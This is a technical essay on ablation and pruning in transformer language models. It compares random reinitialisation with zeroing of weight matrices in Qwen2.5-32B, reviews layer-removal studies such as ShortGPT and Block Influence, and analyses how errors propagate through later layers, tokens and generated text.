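One can construct a case where a random q_proj is better than a zeroed one. Suppose a trained head attends only to the first of a text's 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that this token's key is so much longer than the others that a random query gives it either by far the highest score or by far the lowest, with equal probability. In half of the draws, the head attends to the first token, as it was trained to. In the other half, it ignores the first token and averages the rest, with a squared error that we can call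 D². The average error of a random q_proj is therefore 0.5 D². A zeroed q_proj always gives the first token a weight of 0.001, for an error of 0.998 D².

Real heads are less extreme. If random queries favour every token equally often, the mean of their updates is the plain average that zeroing produces, and their variation around it is extra error, so zeroing again does less harm. The trained keys determine which case is closer to the truth, so the two methods have to be compared by experiment.

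A random gate_proj also has the advantage of letting through part of what the intact up_proj computes, all of which a zeroed gate_proj would block. That part may resemble the trained update, though the random gate adds noise to it. Some of the signal gets through because SiLU suppresses negative numbers more than positive ones, which makes a random gate positive on average. The average is about 0.37 when the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the input has a width of 5,120 and entries with a typical size of 1.

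### How large the noise is in Qwen2.5-32B

The noise is easiest to judge by its root-mean-square size, the square root of the average squared entry. For a random matrix it is:

```
size of noise = σ · √d_in · size of input
```

Here d_in is the number of entries in the input. In Qwen2.5-32B, this is 5,120 for six of the seven matrices. Five of them read the stream, and o_proj receives 128 numbers from each of 40 heads. The seventh, down_proj, receives 27,648 numbers.

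With Shao and Wu's standard deviation of 0.02, the noise is therefore 0.02 × √5,120 ≈ 1.43 times the size of the input for the first six matrices and 0.02 × √27,648 ≈ 3.33 times for down_proj. How this compares with zeroing depends on the size of the trained output. The table shows the comparison for two assumed sizes.

| | o_proj | down_proj |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the input | 5,120 | 27,648 |
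| Size of the noise, relative to the input | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| Squared error compared with zeroing, if the trained output is as large as the input | 3.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Squared error compared with zeroing, if the trained output is half as large as the input | 9.2 times | 45.2 times |

These ratios don't show that a random down_proj adds more noise to the stream than a random o_proj. The factor of 3.33 applies to down_proj's input, and the gate may leave many entries of that input close to zero. Finding the actual amount of noise would require measuring the size of both inputs while the model runs.

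The same standard deviation produces more noise relative to the input in wider models. In the smallest version of GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives noise of only 0.55 times the input. The MNIST networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues used PyTorch's default, which accounts for width by drawing each weight uniformly between −1/√d_in and 1/√d_in, so the noise is 0.58 times the input whatever the width. In Qwen2.5-32B, Shao and Wu's standard deviation produces about 2.5 times as much noise as the PyTorch default would for most matrices, and almost 6 times as much for down_proj.

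A third option is to use random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes models whose matrices are randomised this way. Applied to a single module, this would be a cleaner test than a fixed 0.02, because the random matrix would differ from the trained one in the arrangement of its weights but not in their overall size.

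### A fixed scramble

"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for what a random matrix adds. The experimenter draws the numbers once, and the model then uses the same matrix for every token of the reply. The same input always gives the same output, and similar inputs give similar outputs. For two inputs x and y, the average dot product of the outputs is:

```
average of (Rx)·(Ry) = σ² · d_out · (x·y)
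```

A random o_proj with 5,120 output dimensions nearly preserves the angle between two inputs. So it passes on much of the information it receives, but in directions that the later blocks weren't trained to use. Resample ablation instead inserts content that the later blocks can use but that comes from another text.

The consistency can also make things worse. The inputs of different tokens usually have something in common, and a fixed matrix turns this common part into the same wrong vector for every token, which averaging doesn't remove. If the model instead added fresh noise for every token, an attention head averaging over 1,000 tokens would reduce the noise about 32-fold.

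Training can make use of fixed random weights. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer with random weights can learn many tasks when only its embeddings are trained. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes a milder case in BERT, an older 12-layer language model. Reinitialising a single layer and then training the model on the task had little effect on three language tasks, except when the first layer was reinitialised for one of them.

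Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNets on ImageNet with most residual blocks frozen at their random starting values, and compared them with networks that lacked those blocks. With the frozen blocks, the 152-layer ResNet misclassified 35.8% of images, compared with 41.5% without them, so the random blocks helped. In the 50-layer ResNet, the frozen blocks increased the error from 41.5% to 44.4%.

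In all of these cases, other parts of the network could adapt to the random weights, but Shao and Wu did not retrain their model after reinitialising a module. Their results therefore show how much the other trained modules rely on the exact form of that module's output. The same random module might do little harm after some retraining.

### Models with additional normalisation

The calculation assumes that a module's output is added to the stream without being normalised, as in Qwen2.5. Some transformers normalise the output of the attention part or the MLP before adding it. The size of the random weights then doesn't matter, because normalisation gives the random update roughly the size of the trained one. The two updates are uncorrelated, so the average squared error is about 2‖a‖², compared with ‖a‖² for zeroing. This rules out the ratios of 12 or 45 in the table, but an experimenter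 also can't reduce the damage by choosing a smaller σ.

The 2017 transformer instead normalises the stream after each addition, so a large random update shrinks everything already in the stream. If the update is as large as the stream and uncorrelated with it, the old content keeps about 71% of its size. In Qwen2.5, this shrinking happens only in the normalised copies that later parts of the model read.

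Other models normalise queries and keys before comparing them. Even if the random weights are tiny, a random query then has the same size as a trained one and differs only in direction, so the head still arbitrarily favours some tokens over others. A zeroed query remains zero after RMSNorm, so the head still produces the plain average. Reinitialising q_proj with very small numbers is therefore a close substitute for zeroing it in Qwen2.5, but not in these models.

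## Removing whole layers: what survives and what does not

Unlike a reinitialised layer, a removed layer adds no noise to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5, removing a layer has exactly the same effect as zeroing the outputs of its attention and MLP. Pruning studies that delete layers therefore also show what a model can do without those outputs.

### Removal as double zeroing

With o_proj and down_proj both zeroed, the block's attention update a and MLP update m are zero:

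```
x′ = x + a = x + 0 = x
x″ = x′ + m = x + 0 = x
```

When a block is removed, its input x passes unchanged to the next block. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) defines removal in the same way. It also drops the block's two normalisation steps, which changes nothing because they only prepare the inputs to attention and the MLP. Removing blocks 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B deletes each block's attention and MLP outputs. These make up 52 of the 129 terms in the residual stream, twice as many as zeroing o_proj alone would delete.

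Whether removing a layer is equivalent to zeroing its attention and MLP output matrices depends on the architecture. GPT-2 has biases on these matrices, so zeroing only the weights leaves two constant vectors that removal would delete. The 2017 transformer normalises the stream after each addition, so a block with zeroed outputs still normalises it twice, while removal skips both steps. Google's Gemma 3 normalises each part's output before adding it to the stream, but zeroing and removal still match because RMSNorm turns a zero vector into a zero vector.

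### Why the remaining blocks can still work

The stream vector has the same number of entries at every depth, so any block can take any other block's output as its input. Whether the result is useful depends on how much the input has changed. Suppose a block with total update f comes directly before a block with total update g:

```
Both blocks:        x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))
First one removed:  x + g(x)
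Difference:         f(x) + [ g(x + f(x)) − g(x) ]
```

The first term of the difference is the missing update. The bracketed term is the change in the second block's update caused by its altered input. If f(x) is small compared with x, the second block receives almost the input it had in training, and both terms are usually small.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from the fact that each block depends on those before it, so the error from removing a layer reaches every later block. If every block computed its update from the initial vector alone, the bracket would always be zero, and losing one of many terms would rarely matter. From this dependence between blocks, they predicted that deep layers would be easier to remove than shallow ones, and that a run of layers would be easy to remove if its output resembled its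 input.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested how well layers work with one another's outputs by copying one layer's weights over another's in GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers. The copying changed the model's predictions only slightly for 98 of the 276 possible pairs, but drastically for every pair that included the first or last layer. A related test swaps the positions of two layers, so both still run. Garcia cites a 2016 paper on ResNets by Veit and colleagues for this idea.

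### Block Influence

If a layer that barely changes the stream is easy to remove, one can look for such layers without removing any. Men, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a score for this purpose called Block Influence (BI):

```
BI = 1 − average of  (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)
```

Here x is the stream vector entering the block, y is the vector leaving it, and the average is over the tokens of some sample texts. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between x and y. If a block adds an update at right angles to the stream, BI is 0.005 when the update is a tenth as long as the stream and 0.29 when it is equally long.

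Men and colleagues chose the cosine because the parts of a block read a normalised copy of the stream, so the vector's direction matters more than its length. But a block that only lengthens the vector has a BI of 0, even though removing it would give every later update more weight relative to the rest of the stream.

The ShortGPT method deletes the layers with the lowest BI, without retraining. Men and colleagues applied it to four models from the Llama 2 and Baichuan2 families, deleting about a quarter of the layers. The models kept 87% to 92% of their average score on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 55.0% before deletion and 54.7% after losing 10 of its 40 layers, though the paper's introduction gives 52.2% for the pruned model. The same model's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems, which require a written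 solution, fell from 28.9% to 2.4%.

Men and colleagues also trained models with each of the two arrangements of normalisation. A layer's input and output tended to be more similar when the model normalised only the copy of the stream that enters each part, as Qwen2.5 does, than when it normalised the stream itself. Normalising only the copy may therefore partly explain why models tolerate layer removal, and findings from models like Qwen2.5 may not carry over to transformers of the original 2017 design.

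### Removing up to half the layers

Gromov and colleagues removed one run of consecutive layers at a time. To choose a run of a given length, they measured the angle between the vector entering the run and the vector leaving it, and deleted the run with the smallest angle. They measured it at the last token of each text, the only one that can attend to the whole text. They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, both directly after the deletion and after a small amount of retraining ("healing") on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

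Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to 25%, the level of random guessing among four answers. The drop came after roughly 45% to 55% of the layers were gone in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in the first generation of Qwen. Llama-2-70B could therefore lose up to about half of its 80 layers before its MMLU accuracy collapsed, but even light pruning lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems.

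Healing delayed the collapse in MMLU accuracy only slightly, but it greatly improved the prediction of ordinary text. Without healing, the prediction error rose to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, whereas with healing it grew slowly and steadily, even past that point.

Gromov and colleagues then tried a simpler rule, deleting the deepest layers except the last one. This worked poorly without healing, but after healing it did almost as well as choosing which run of layers to delete by angle. They take this as strong evidence that the retraining repairs the junction between the layers on either side of the gap rather than teaching the model new knowledge. Tests after healing measure what the remaining layers can do once they have adapted, so an ablation meant to find out what those layers could already do has to test the unhealed model.

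Shao and Wu removed 26 of Qwen2.5-32B's 64 layers (41%) without retraining. That is twice the share at which the first Qwen models collapsed on MMLU. Qwen2.5-32B is newer and deeper, so its threshold may differ, but a collapse would not be surprising, whatever the removed layers do.

### The same number of layers, very different damage

The number of removed layers alone is a poor guide to the damage. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) removed single layers from LLaMA-2-7B. The intact model has 32 layers and a perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia text. Removing either of the first two layers was catastrophic, but for 21 of the 31 layers they could test, perplexity rose by less than 0.5. The smallest increase was 0.22, for layer 12.

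They then removed several layers at once, choosing them in different ways. One method picked the layers whose error ratio ρ was closest to 1, meaning an existing error changes little in size as it passes through them. The table shows the resulting perplexity without retraining.

| Layers removed | Best set | ρ closest to 1 | Lowest Block Influence | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
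| 4 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |

Basu and colleagues say the "best set" column comes from searching every possible set. For eight layers, this would mean testing 7.9 million pruned models, an enormous search for a model of this size, so it is safer to read the column as the best sets they found, not necessarily the best possible.

With eight layers to remove, the two scores selected entirely different ones. Block Influence selected layers between 21 and 29, while ρ selected mostly layers between 7 and 14. Removing the deeper set raised perplexity far more, but did not lower accuracy more on four multiple-choice tests. In a separate run with slightly different perplexities, average accuracy was 72.3% for the intact model, 59.9% without the deeper set, and 58.3% without the layers ρ selected.

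Results varied even more when the layers were chosen at random. Basu and colleagues removed four random layers from Mistral-7B in each of three trials, and perplexity ranged from 8.7 to 134.7. Removing the four layers with the lowest Block Influence gave 8.2. In Qwen3.5-2B, removing the layers with the lowest Block Influence raised perplexity from 13.5 to 46.2, while removing layers from the end raised it to 2,467. A single experiment that removes a few layers therefore can't show how well a model generally works without that many layers.

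Similarity scores are also weak predictors of the damage caused by removing a particular layer. Men and colleagues report that layers with higher Block Influence tend to do more damage when removed from Llama-2-7B. Basu and colleagues found no significant relation in that model or in Mistral-7B. Their own score had a rank correlation with the damage of 0.46 in Llama-2-7B but only a non-significant 0.12 in Mistral-7B.

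Garcia compared choosing layers to remove by a similarity measure with choosing them by how much the model's predictions changed when pairs of layers were exchanged. In Qwen3-8B, the first method led to removing layer 7, which raised perplexity by 9.6%, and the second to removing layer 17, which raised it by only 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%, respectively. Two vectors can be similar overall and still differ in the few directions that later layers depend on.

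### Attention parts and MLP parts

Because removing a block deletes two updates, the damage could come mainly from one of them. Men and colleagues separated the two in the last layer of Llama-2-7B, measuring perplexity on passages from books:

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention part | 7.65 |
| MLP | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Nearly all the damage from removing the last layer comes from losing its MLP. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works together with the matrix that converts the final vector into token scores, so the last layer may be a special case.

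Removing MLPs also does more damage than removing attention modules when researchers remove several from across the model. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, report figures from Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), who pruned Mistral. Its MMLU accuracy stayed above 0.6 with up to 12 attention modules removed but fell below 0.3 with four MLPs removed. They also report results from *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which Mistral's average accuracy across several tasks fell from 70.3% to 69.7% without eight attention modules and to 53.4% without eight MLPs. The gap was smaller for a LLaMA model, whose accuracy fell from 68.2% to 68.1% without the attention modules and to 61.9% without the MLPs.

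Size explains part of this difference. Based on Mistral 7B's published dimensions, an MLP holds about 176 million weights and an attention part about 42 million, so removing four MLPs cuts about 700 million weights and removing 12 attention parts cuts about 500 million. That gap is hardly large enough to explain why removing the MLPs ruins the model's MMLU score while removing the attention parts leaves it nearly intact.

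A search that can remove either attention or MLPs also tends to remove more attention. *FinerCut* (2024) used such a search to remove a quarter of these parts, mostly attention. It removed all the attention in layers 18 to 28 of Llama3-8B and layers 40 to 70 of Llama3-70B, leaving many consecutive MLPs. In Mixtral-8x7B, where each MLP consists of several alternative "experts", it removed a more even mix of attention and MLPs.

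Attention is not always the better thing to cut. *Shortened LLaMA* (2024) compares removing individual attention and MLP modules with removing whole blocks, both followed by retraining. For models with more than 5 billion parameters, removing individual modules gave better task accuracy but worse perplexity. For smaller models, removing whole blocks was better on every measure. The paper suggests that consecutive MLPs with no attention between them may handle interactions between words badly.

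Stable accuracy can also hide other changes. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention parts from each of five models. With eight removed, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.2% on easy science questions but rose from 62.3% to 71.7% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Across the five models, confidence often matched accuracy less closely after the removals, even where accuracy stayed stable.

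Shao and Wu's experiment fits the general pattern in pruning. Their model could still converse without the attention updates of blocks 5 to 30, but not without the MLP updates. Tropeano and colleagues cite Shao and Wu as evidence that MLPs are critical for reasoning, but Shao and Wu link reasoning mainly to o_proj.

### Why losses do not add up

If each removal did its damage independently, the effect of removing several layers could be predicted from the effect of removing each one. A model's prediction error is the logarithm of its perplexity, so adding increases in error means multiplying the perplexity. The intact LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47, so a removal that raises perplexity by less than 0.5 multiplies it by less than 1.092. Eight such removals, if independent, would bring it to about 11 at most. The best set that Basu and colleagues report gave 11.6, and the other choices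 gave 14.6 to 25.4.

Removing just two layers can badly damage a small model. Koltcov and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model specialised in maths, on three types of differential equation. They scored its answers with BLEU, which measures how closely the notation matches a reference answer, and allowed a drop of at most 0.01 for each type. Without layer 5, none of the three scores fell. Without layers 5 and 17, the score on second-order equations fell by 0.077. The intact model solved 80% of these equations correctly, compared with 74% without layer 5, 26% without layers 5 and 17, and 6% without layers 15 and 17, the pair that Block Influence selected.

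This model can lose one layer but not two, and even one is borderline. On a second computer, where rounding differences led to slightly different answers, the model without layer 5 missed the limit by 0.0005. An AI agent then tried to repair the model by editing up to 131,072 of its weights. Two of its three attempts met the limit on the problems used for the search, but both narrowly missed it on new ones. Comparing the removal of layer 5 with the removal of both layers can't show on its own whether the two removals made each other worse or whether layer 17 is more important.

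Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured such interactions directly. They divided four models into groups of two adjacent layers and tested every possible set of up to six groups (four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models in all. With c standing for the increase in prediction error, the interaction between groups i and j is:

```
interaction(i, j) = c(i and j removed) − c(i removed) − c(j removed)
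```

A few groups of layers, usually the first ones, more than doubled perplexity when removed alone. Removing two of these critical groups together did much less damage than the sum of their separate effects (a strongly negative interaction), because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. The interaction was positive among the other groups, meaning that removing two did more damage than the sum. This effect was strongest between neighbours and almost disappeared when the groups were more than about 10 layers apart.

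Su and colleagues replaced each removed group with its average update, rather than with nothing, to test whether the later layers fail because the missing updates leave them with an unfamiliar input (the problem Li and Janson call spoofing). The interaction remained, so they conclude that it comes from the lost computation. Only one of the other explanations they tried had partial support. In two of the four models, groups that compute similar updates interacted more strongly. Such groups may substitute for each other, so that the model copes with losing either of them but not both.

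Removing consecutive layers is usually a bad choice because neighbouring layers interact. Whenever Su and colleagues removed at least four groups without repair, the best set consisted of two or three separate runs, and the best single run gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) had reported that removing consecutive layers was harmful and that removing every other layer was hard to beat. Shao and Wu removed blocks 5 to 30, a single run of 26 layers, which is an especially damaging way to remove 41% of a model.

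### How repair changes which layers matter

Su and colleagues repeated the search with a repair that requires no further training of the model. For each group of consecutive removed layers, they fitted one matrix that maps the output of the last MLP before the gap to an approximation of what the missing layers would have added. They merged this matrix into that MLP's down_proj, so the repaired model is no larger than the pruned one. The table shows perplexities, and its last two columns include the repair.

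| Model | Layers removed | Intact | Best set without repair | Same set, repaired | Best set for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

The best set for repair was a single run of neighbouring layers, or one run plus one more, rather than two or three scattered ones. One matrix can approximate the joint effect of neighbouring layers, including much of their interaction. Scattered gaps each need their own matrix, fitted as if the rest of the model were intact. In Qwen3-14B, repairing the scattered set made the result slightly worse.

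Results on removing consecutive layers differ partly because some studies retrain the model afterwards. Gromov and colleagues deleted a run of deep layers with little lasting harm to next-token prediction because retraining repaired the damage. Without retraining, a similar run is often close to the worst choice of layers to remove, as measured by perplexity. A pruning study that includes retraining therefore can't show which layers a model depends on when it isn't retrained.

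The best choice of layers to remove also depends on what the experimenter measures. Su and colleagues removed eight layers from Llama-3.1-8B and repaired the model each time. Removing the set chosen for low perplexity on Wikipedia text gave a perplexity of 22.6 but an MMLU accuracy of only 27.0%, barely above guessing. Removing the deeper layers selected by Block Influence gave a worse perplexity, 39.4, but an accuracy of 67.1%, close to the intact model's 68.4%. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compared seven search methods on three model families. It also found that different objectives led to different patterns of removal, and it suggests that there may be no universal ranking of layers.

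## How damage spreads through later layers and later tokens

Ablating a layer changes the input of every layer after it, so intact layers can add to the damage. An error passes from layer to layer through the residual stream, from token to token through attention, and from one forward pass to the next through the generated tokens.

### From one block to the next

Let h_t be the stream vector that enters block t in the intact model, and ĥ_t the vector at the same place in the damaged model. The error is the difference, e_t = ĥ_t − h_t. If block t itself is intact and adds a total update F_t, the error after it is:

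```
e_{t+1} = e_t + [ F_t(ĥ_t) − F_t(h_t) ]
```

As with a removed layer, the bracketed term is the change in the block's update. The error shrinks only if this change points far enough in the opposite direction. A damaged block also adds a new error.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) derive that RMSNorm divides a small error by the size of the residual stream and removes the part that points along the stream vector, since lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalised copy. The attention part and the MLP therefore receive a reduced error, while the full error continues along the stream.

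Because every part reads a normalised copy, an error matters mainly in proportion to the stream. Basu and colleagues therefore track the relative squared error V and its change from one layer to the next, the error ratio ρ:

```
V(t) = ‖e_t‖² / ‖h_t‖²
ρ_t  = V(t+1) / V(t)
```

A V of 0.01 means that the error is a tenth as long as the stream vector. Because V measures the error relative to the stream, it can fall while the error grows, as long as the stream grows faster. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the squared length of the stream grows about 123-fold. Basu and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.25 there, so the squared length of the error must have grown about 31-fold. The error became more than five times as long, although it shrank relative to the stream.

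### How errors build up over many blocks

Small differences in ρ compound over many blocks. If every block has a ρ of 1.1, 20 blocks multiply V by 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7. If every block has a ρ of 0.9, they multiply it by 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The error's length relative to the stream scales with the square root of V, so it changes to about 2.6 times its original value in the first case and 0.35 times in the second.

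Shao and Wu damaged 26 consecutive blocks, each of which adds a new error. Suppose each new error contributes the same amount c to V, and the errors are independent. Their squared lengths then add on average, because the cross terms cancel. Immediately after the last damaged block, the total is:

```
V = c · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ²⁵)
```

| ρ in every block | One error after 20 blocks | Total from 26 damaged blocks |
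|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 times its first V | 9.4 c |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 26 c |
| 1.1 | 6.7 times its first V | 109 c |

Errors that all point the same way add up much faster than independent ones. When ρ is 1, the combined error is 26 times as long as a single error, so V is 676 c instead of 26 c. Random matrices drawn separately for each block should produce nearly independent noise at first. Zeroing may produce less independent errors, because it removes trained updates, and those of neighbouring blocks may resemble each other.

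The formula only works while the errors are small. If c is 0.1 and ρ is 1.1, V reaches 10.9, so the error is more than three times as long as the original stream vector. Blocks may respond very differently to such an input than to a slightly disturbed one.

### Is the noise "quickly amplified"?

Shao and Wu claim that "the noise is quickly amplified" after reinitialising, but they give no measurement to support this. Basu and colleagues measured how errors grew in six other models. They added a small random disturbance to the initial token vectors and recorded V after each layer. The table shows how many times V shrank from one layer to the next.

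| Model | Transitions with ρ below 1 | Largest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13 of 23 | 1.11 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 |

Relative error shrank throughout GPT-2 Small, but at only about half of the transitions in Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. If the 14 transitions in Mistral-7B where the error did not shrink all had the largest ρ, and the other 17 left it unchanged, V would grow by a factor of 1.14¹⁴ ≈ 6.3 over the whole model, which is an upper limit. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives about 130, which does not rule out substantial growth, though the true figure is probably far lower. These limits are rough because the largest ρ varied between 1.1 and 1.7 from run to run.

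The ratio is also a poor guide to how much damage a model can tolerate. When Basu and colleagues pruned half of each model's weights, perplexity rose 120-fold in GPT-2 Small, where relative error always shrank, but only 7-fold in LFM2-2.6B, where that error grew at 10 transitions. They attribute the difference partly to wider models being more redundant.

Absolute error behaves differently. Jaca and colleagues changed the input vectors of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B very slightly and measured the length of the resulting error at each layer. In both this model and Phi-4-mini, the error grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle layers and fell in the last ones. "Quickly amplified" therefore fairly describes absolute error in the early layers of these two models, but not in the middle layers.

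The closest evidence for Qwen2.5 comes from experiments that damage the prompt. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on prompts with typos, scanning errors and similar faults, and compared the direction of the average stream vector for the damaged and clean prompts. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, between 21% and 60% of the initial difference disappeared by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, almost none did, except when a word was replaced by a homophone.

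Within the Qwen2.5 family, the build-up was stronger in larger models. The average difference in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times at 7 billion and 4.1 times at 14 billion. Some growth is therefore plausible in the 32-billion-parameter model that Shao and Wu used. But the growth per layer was small. The 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, so the middles of the two thirds are 32 layers apart, and a 4.1-fold increase over that distance is only about 4.5% per layer.

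Together, these measurements don't support fast growth of relative error in the middle of a model. Shao and Wu's results can be explained without it, because they added new noise in 26 blocks, and even with a ρ of 0.9 those errors would add up to more than nine times the V of a single error.

### Error correction and its limits

Several studies report that later layers partly correct errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual stream vector of a single token at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. Beyond a certain angle, the effect increased sharply.

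How far they could rotate the vector depended on the direction. Directions that stand for a concept, such as gender or wealth, left the plateau sooner than random ones did. To check whether the model treats concept directions specially, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotated the vector towards mixtures of two directions. They fitted this rule, where a and b are the parts of the disturbance along each direction, measured in units of the amount that leaves the plateau on its own:

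```
|a|^p + |b|^p = 1
```

If p is 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters in these units. If p is larger than 2, a mixture has to be larger than either pure disturbance to have the same effect. The measured p was about 2.3 for concept directions in six models and about 2 for random directions. At 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger, so concept directions differ measurably but only slightly from random ones.

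Reinitialising a module with random weights adds noise mostly in directions with no particular meaning, which the model seems to tolerate better than error in meaningful directions. Zeroing removes trained updates, so its error may lie more along directions that later layers use. Zeroing could therefore do more harm than reinitialising for errors of equal size, even though reinitialising usually produces the larger error.

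Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2 and found that the stream gradually turned back towards its normal direction in later layers. They conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance, but some of this recovery could reflect the growth of the stream, which makes an error of constant length matter less. The disturbance also continued to influence the output. When they asked the model which of five sentences contained the added vector, the correct answer emerged gradually, reaching an accuracy of 72% around layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing.

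Most of these experiments use much smaller errors than a destroyed matrix causes. Basu and colleagues added disturbances with a scale of 0.001 to 0.1 at the input, and Jaca and colleagues used disturbances with a total length of at most 0.0005. A reinitialised o_proj in Qwen2.5-32B produces noise about 1.4 times the size of the matrix's input. The experiments also leave every layer intact, whereas an ablation across 26 blocks damages layers that might have corrected earlier errors.

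Measurements made with small errors may not predict the effects of large ones, especially those that make the model fail. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted the prompts of several language models, then moved the residual stream step by step from its clean state to its corrupted one. A quarter of the way, a linear approximation predicted the change in the output well. At the full distance, its error was about eight times larger for prompts that the model then answered wrongly than for those it still answered correctly.

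### From one token to the others

Within a single run, an error can reach another position only through attention. The error can change both the information that later tokens receive and which tokens that information comes from.

When Hahami and colleagues disturbed one of five sentences at layer 2, the last token's attention increased most towards that sentence in all 32 attention heads of layer 3. In layers 20 to 31, a head's attention increased most towards the disturbed sentence only 37% of the time on average.

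Garg and Beck traced how errors spread by repairing them inside the model. They ran corrupted prompts, replaced the residual stream at selected tokens with its value for the clean prompt, and measured the effect on the output. In a 10-layer model with attention but no MLPs, replacing the stream at a corrupted token in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of replacing it at an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing it at the corrupted tokens had almost no effect, because the error had already reached other positions. In the late layers, nearly all the effect came from the token that produces the prediction. Five pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

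In these experiments, most of the text starts out undamaged, whereas destroying a matrix affects every token. After the first damaged block, attention therefore can't use intact parts of the text to compensate for damaged ones.

### From one generated token to the next

Damage can change a model's scores without changing the text it produces. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the text changes only when a different token gets the highest score. That token then becomes part of the input for every later run.

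Jaca and colleagues observed how a small difference spreads by generating texts from pairs of almost identical inputs, always choosing the most likely token. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference was visible only inside the model. Then the model chose a different token for one of them, and the texts quickly diverged.

One experiment tested the role of attention by letting each token attend only to the last few tokens. With a window of one token, the texts never diverged, because nothing could carry the disturbance forward. With other very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium-sized windows, the texts often stayed identical until the disturbed prompt was out of reach, and then never diverged. Large windows kept the prompt in reach, and the texts diverged after a delay.

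The chance that damage changes at least one token grows with the length of the reply. If a damaged model has a 1% chance of picking a harmful token at each step, its chance of avoiding one for 200 tokens is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. Not every changed token is harmful, since many sentences have several good continuations. But once a reply contains nonsense, even an intact model would have trouble continuing it sensibly, so some later mistakes may come from the earlier text rather than directly from the damaged module.

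Damage seems to lower accuracy more when the model writes longer answers. Labiosa and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of additional weights, to help models cope with faulty text. Adapters in badly chosen layers clearly lowered accuracy on GSM8K maths problems, where the model writes out its reasoning, but had much less effect on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The tasks differ in other ways, so answer length is only a likely explanation. It would also help explain why some models keep their multiple-choice scores after several layers are removed but can no longer solve written maths problems.

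### Why the first layers are fragile

The first layers build up much of the stream. In GPT-2 Small, the stream is about 11 times as long after the first layer as before it. The layer's update must therefore be at least 10 times as long as the initial token vector, so deleting it immediately gives a V of at least (10/11)² ≈ 0.83. A middle layer usually adds much less relative to the stream it receives.

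When Basu and colleagues compressed one layer of GPT-2 Small at a time, perplexity rose to about 1.5 million for the first layer but stayed between 26 and 29 for layers 6 to 10. Compressing only the first MLP matrix of the first layer raised perplexity from 23 to about 460,000. Their crude compression method exaggerates such figures, and larger models were less affected. In Mistral-7B, removing 90% of the weights in any one layer raised perplexity by at most 33.

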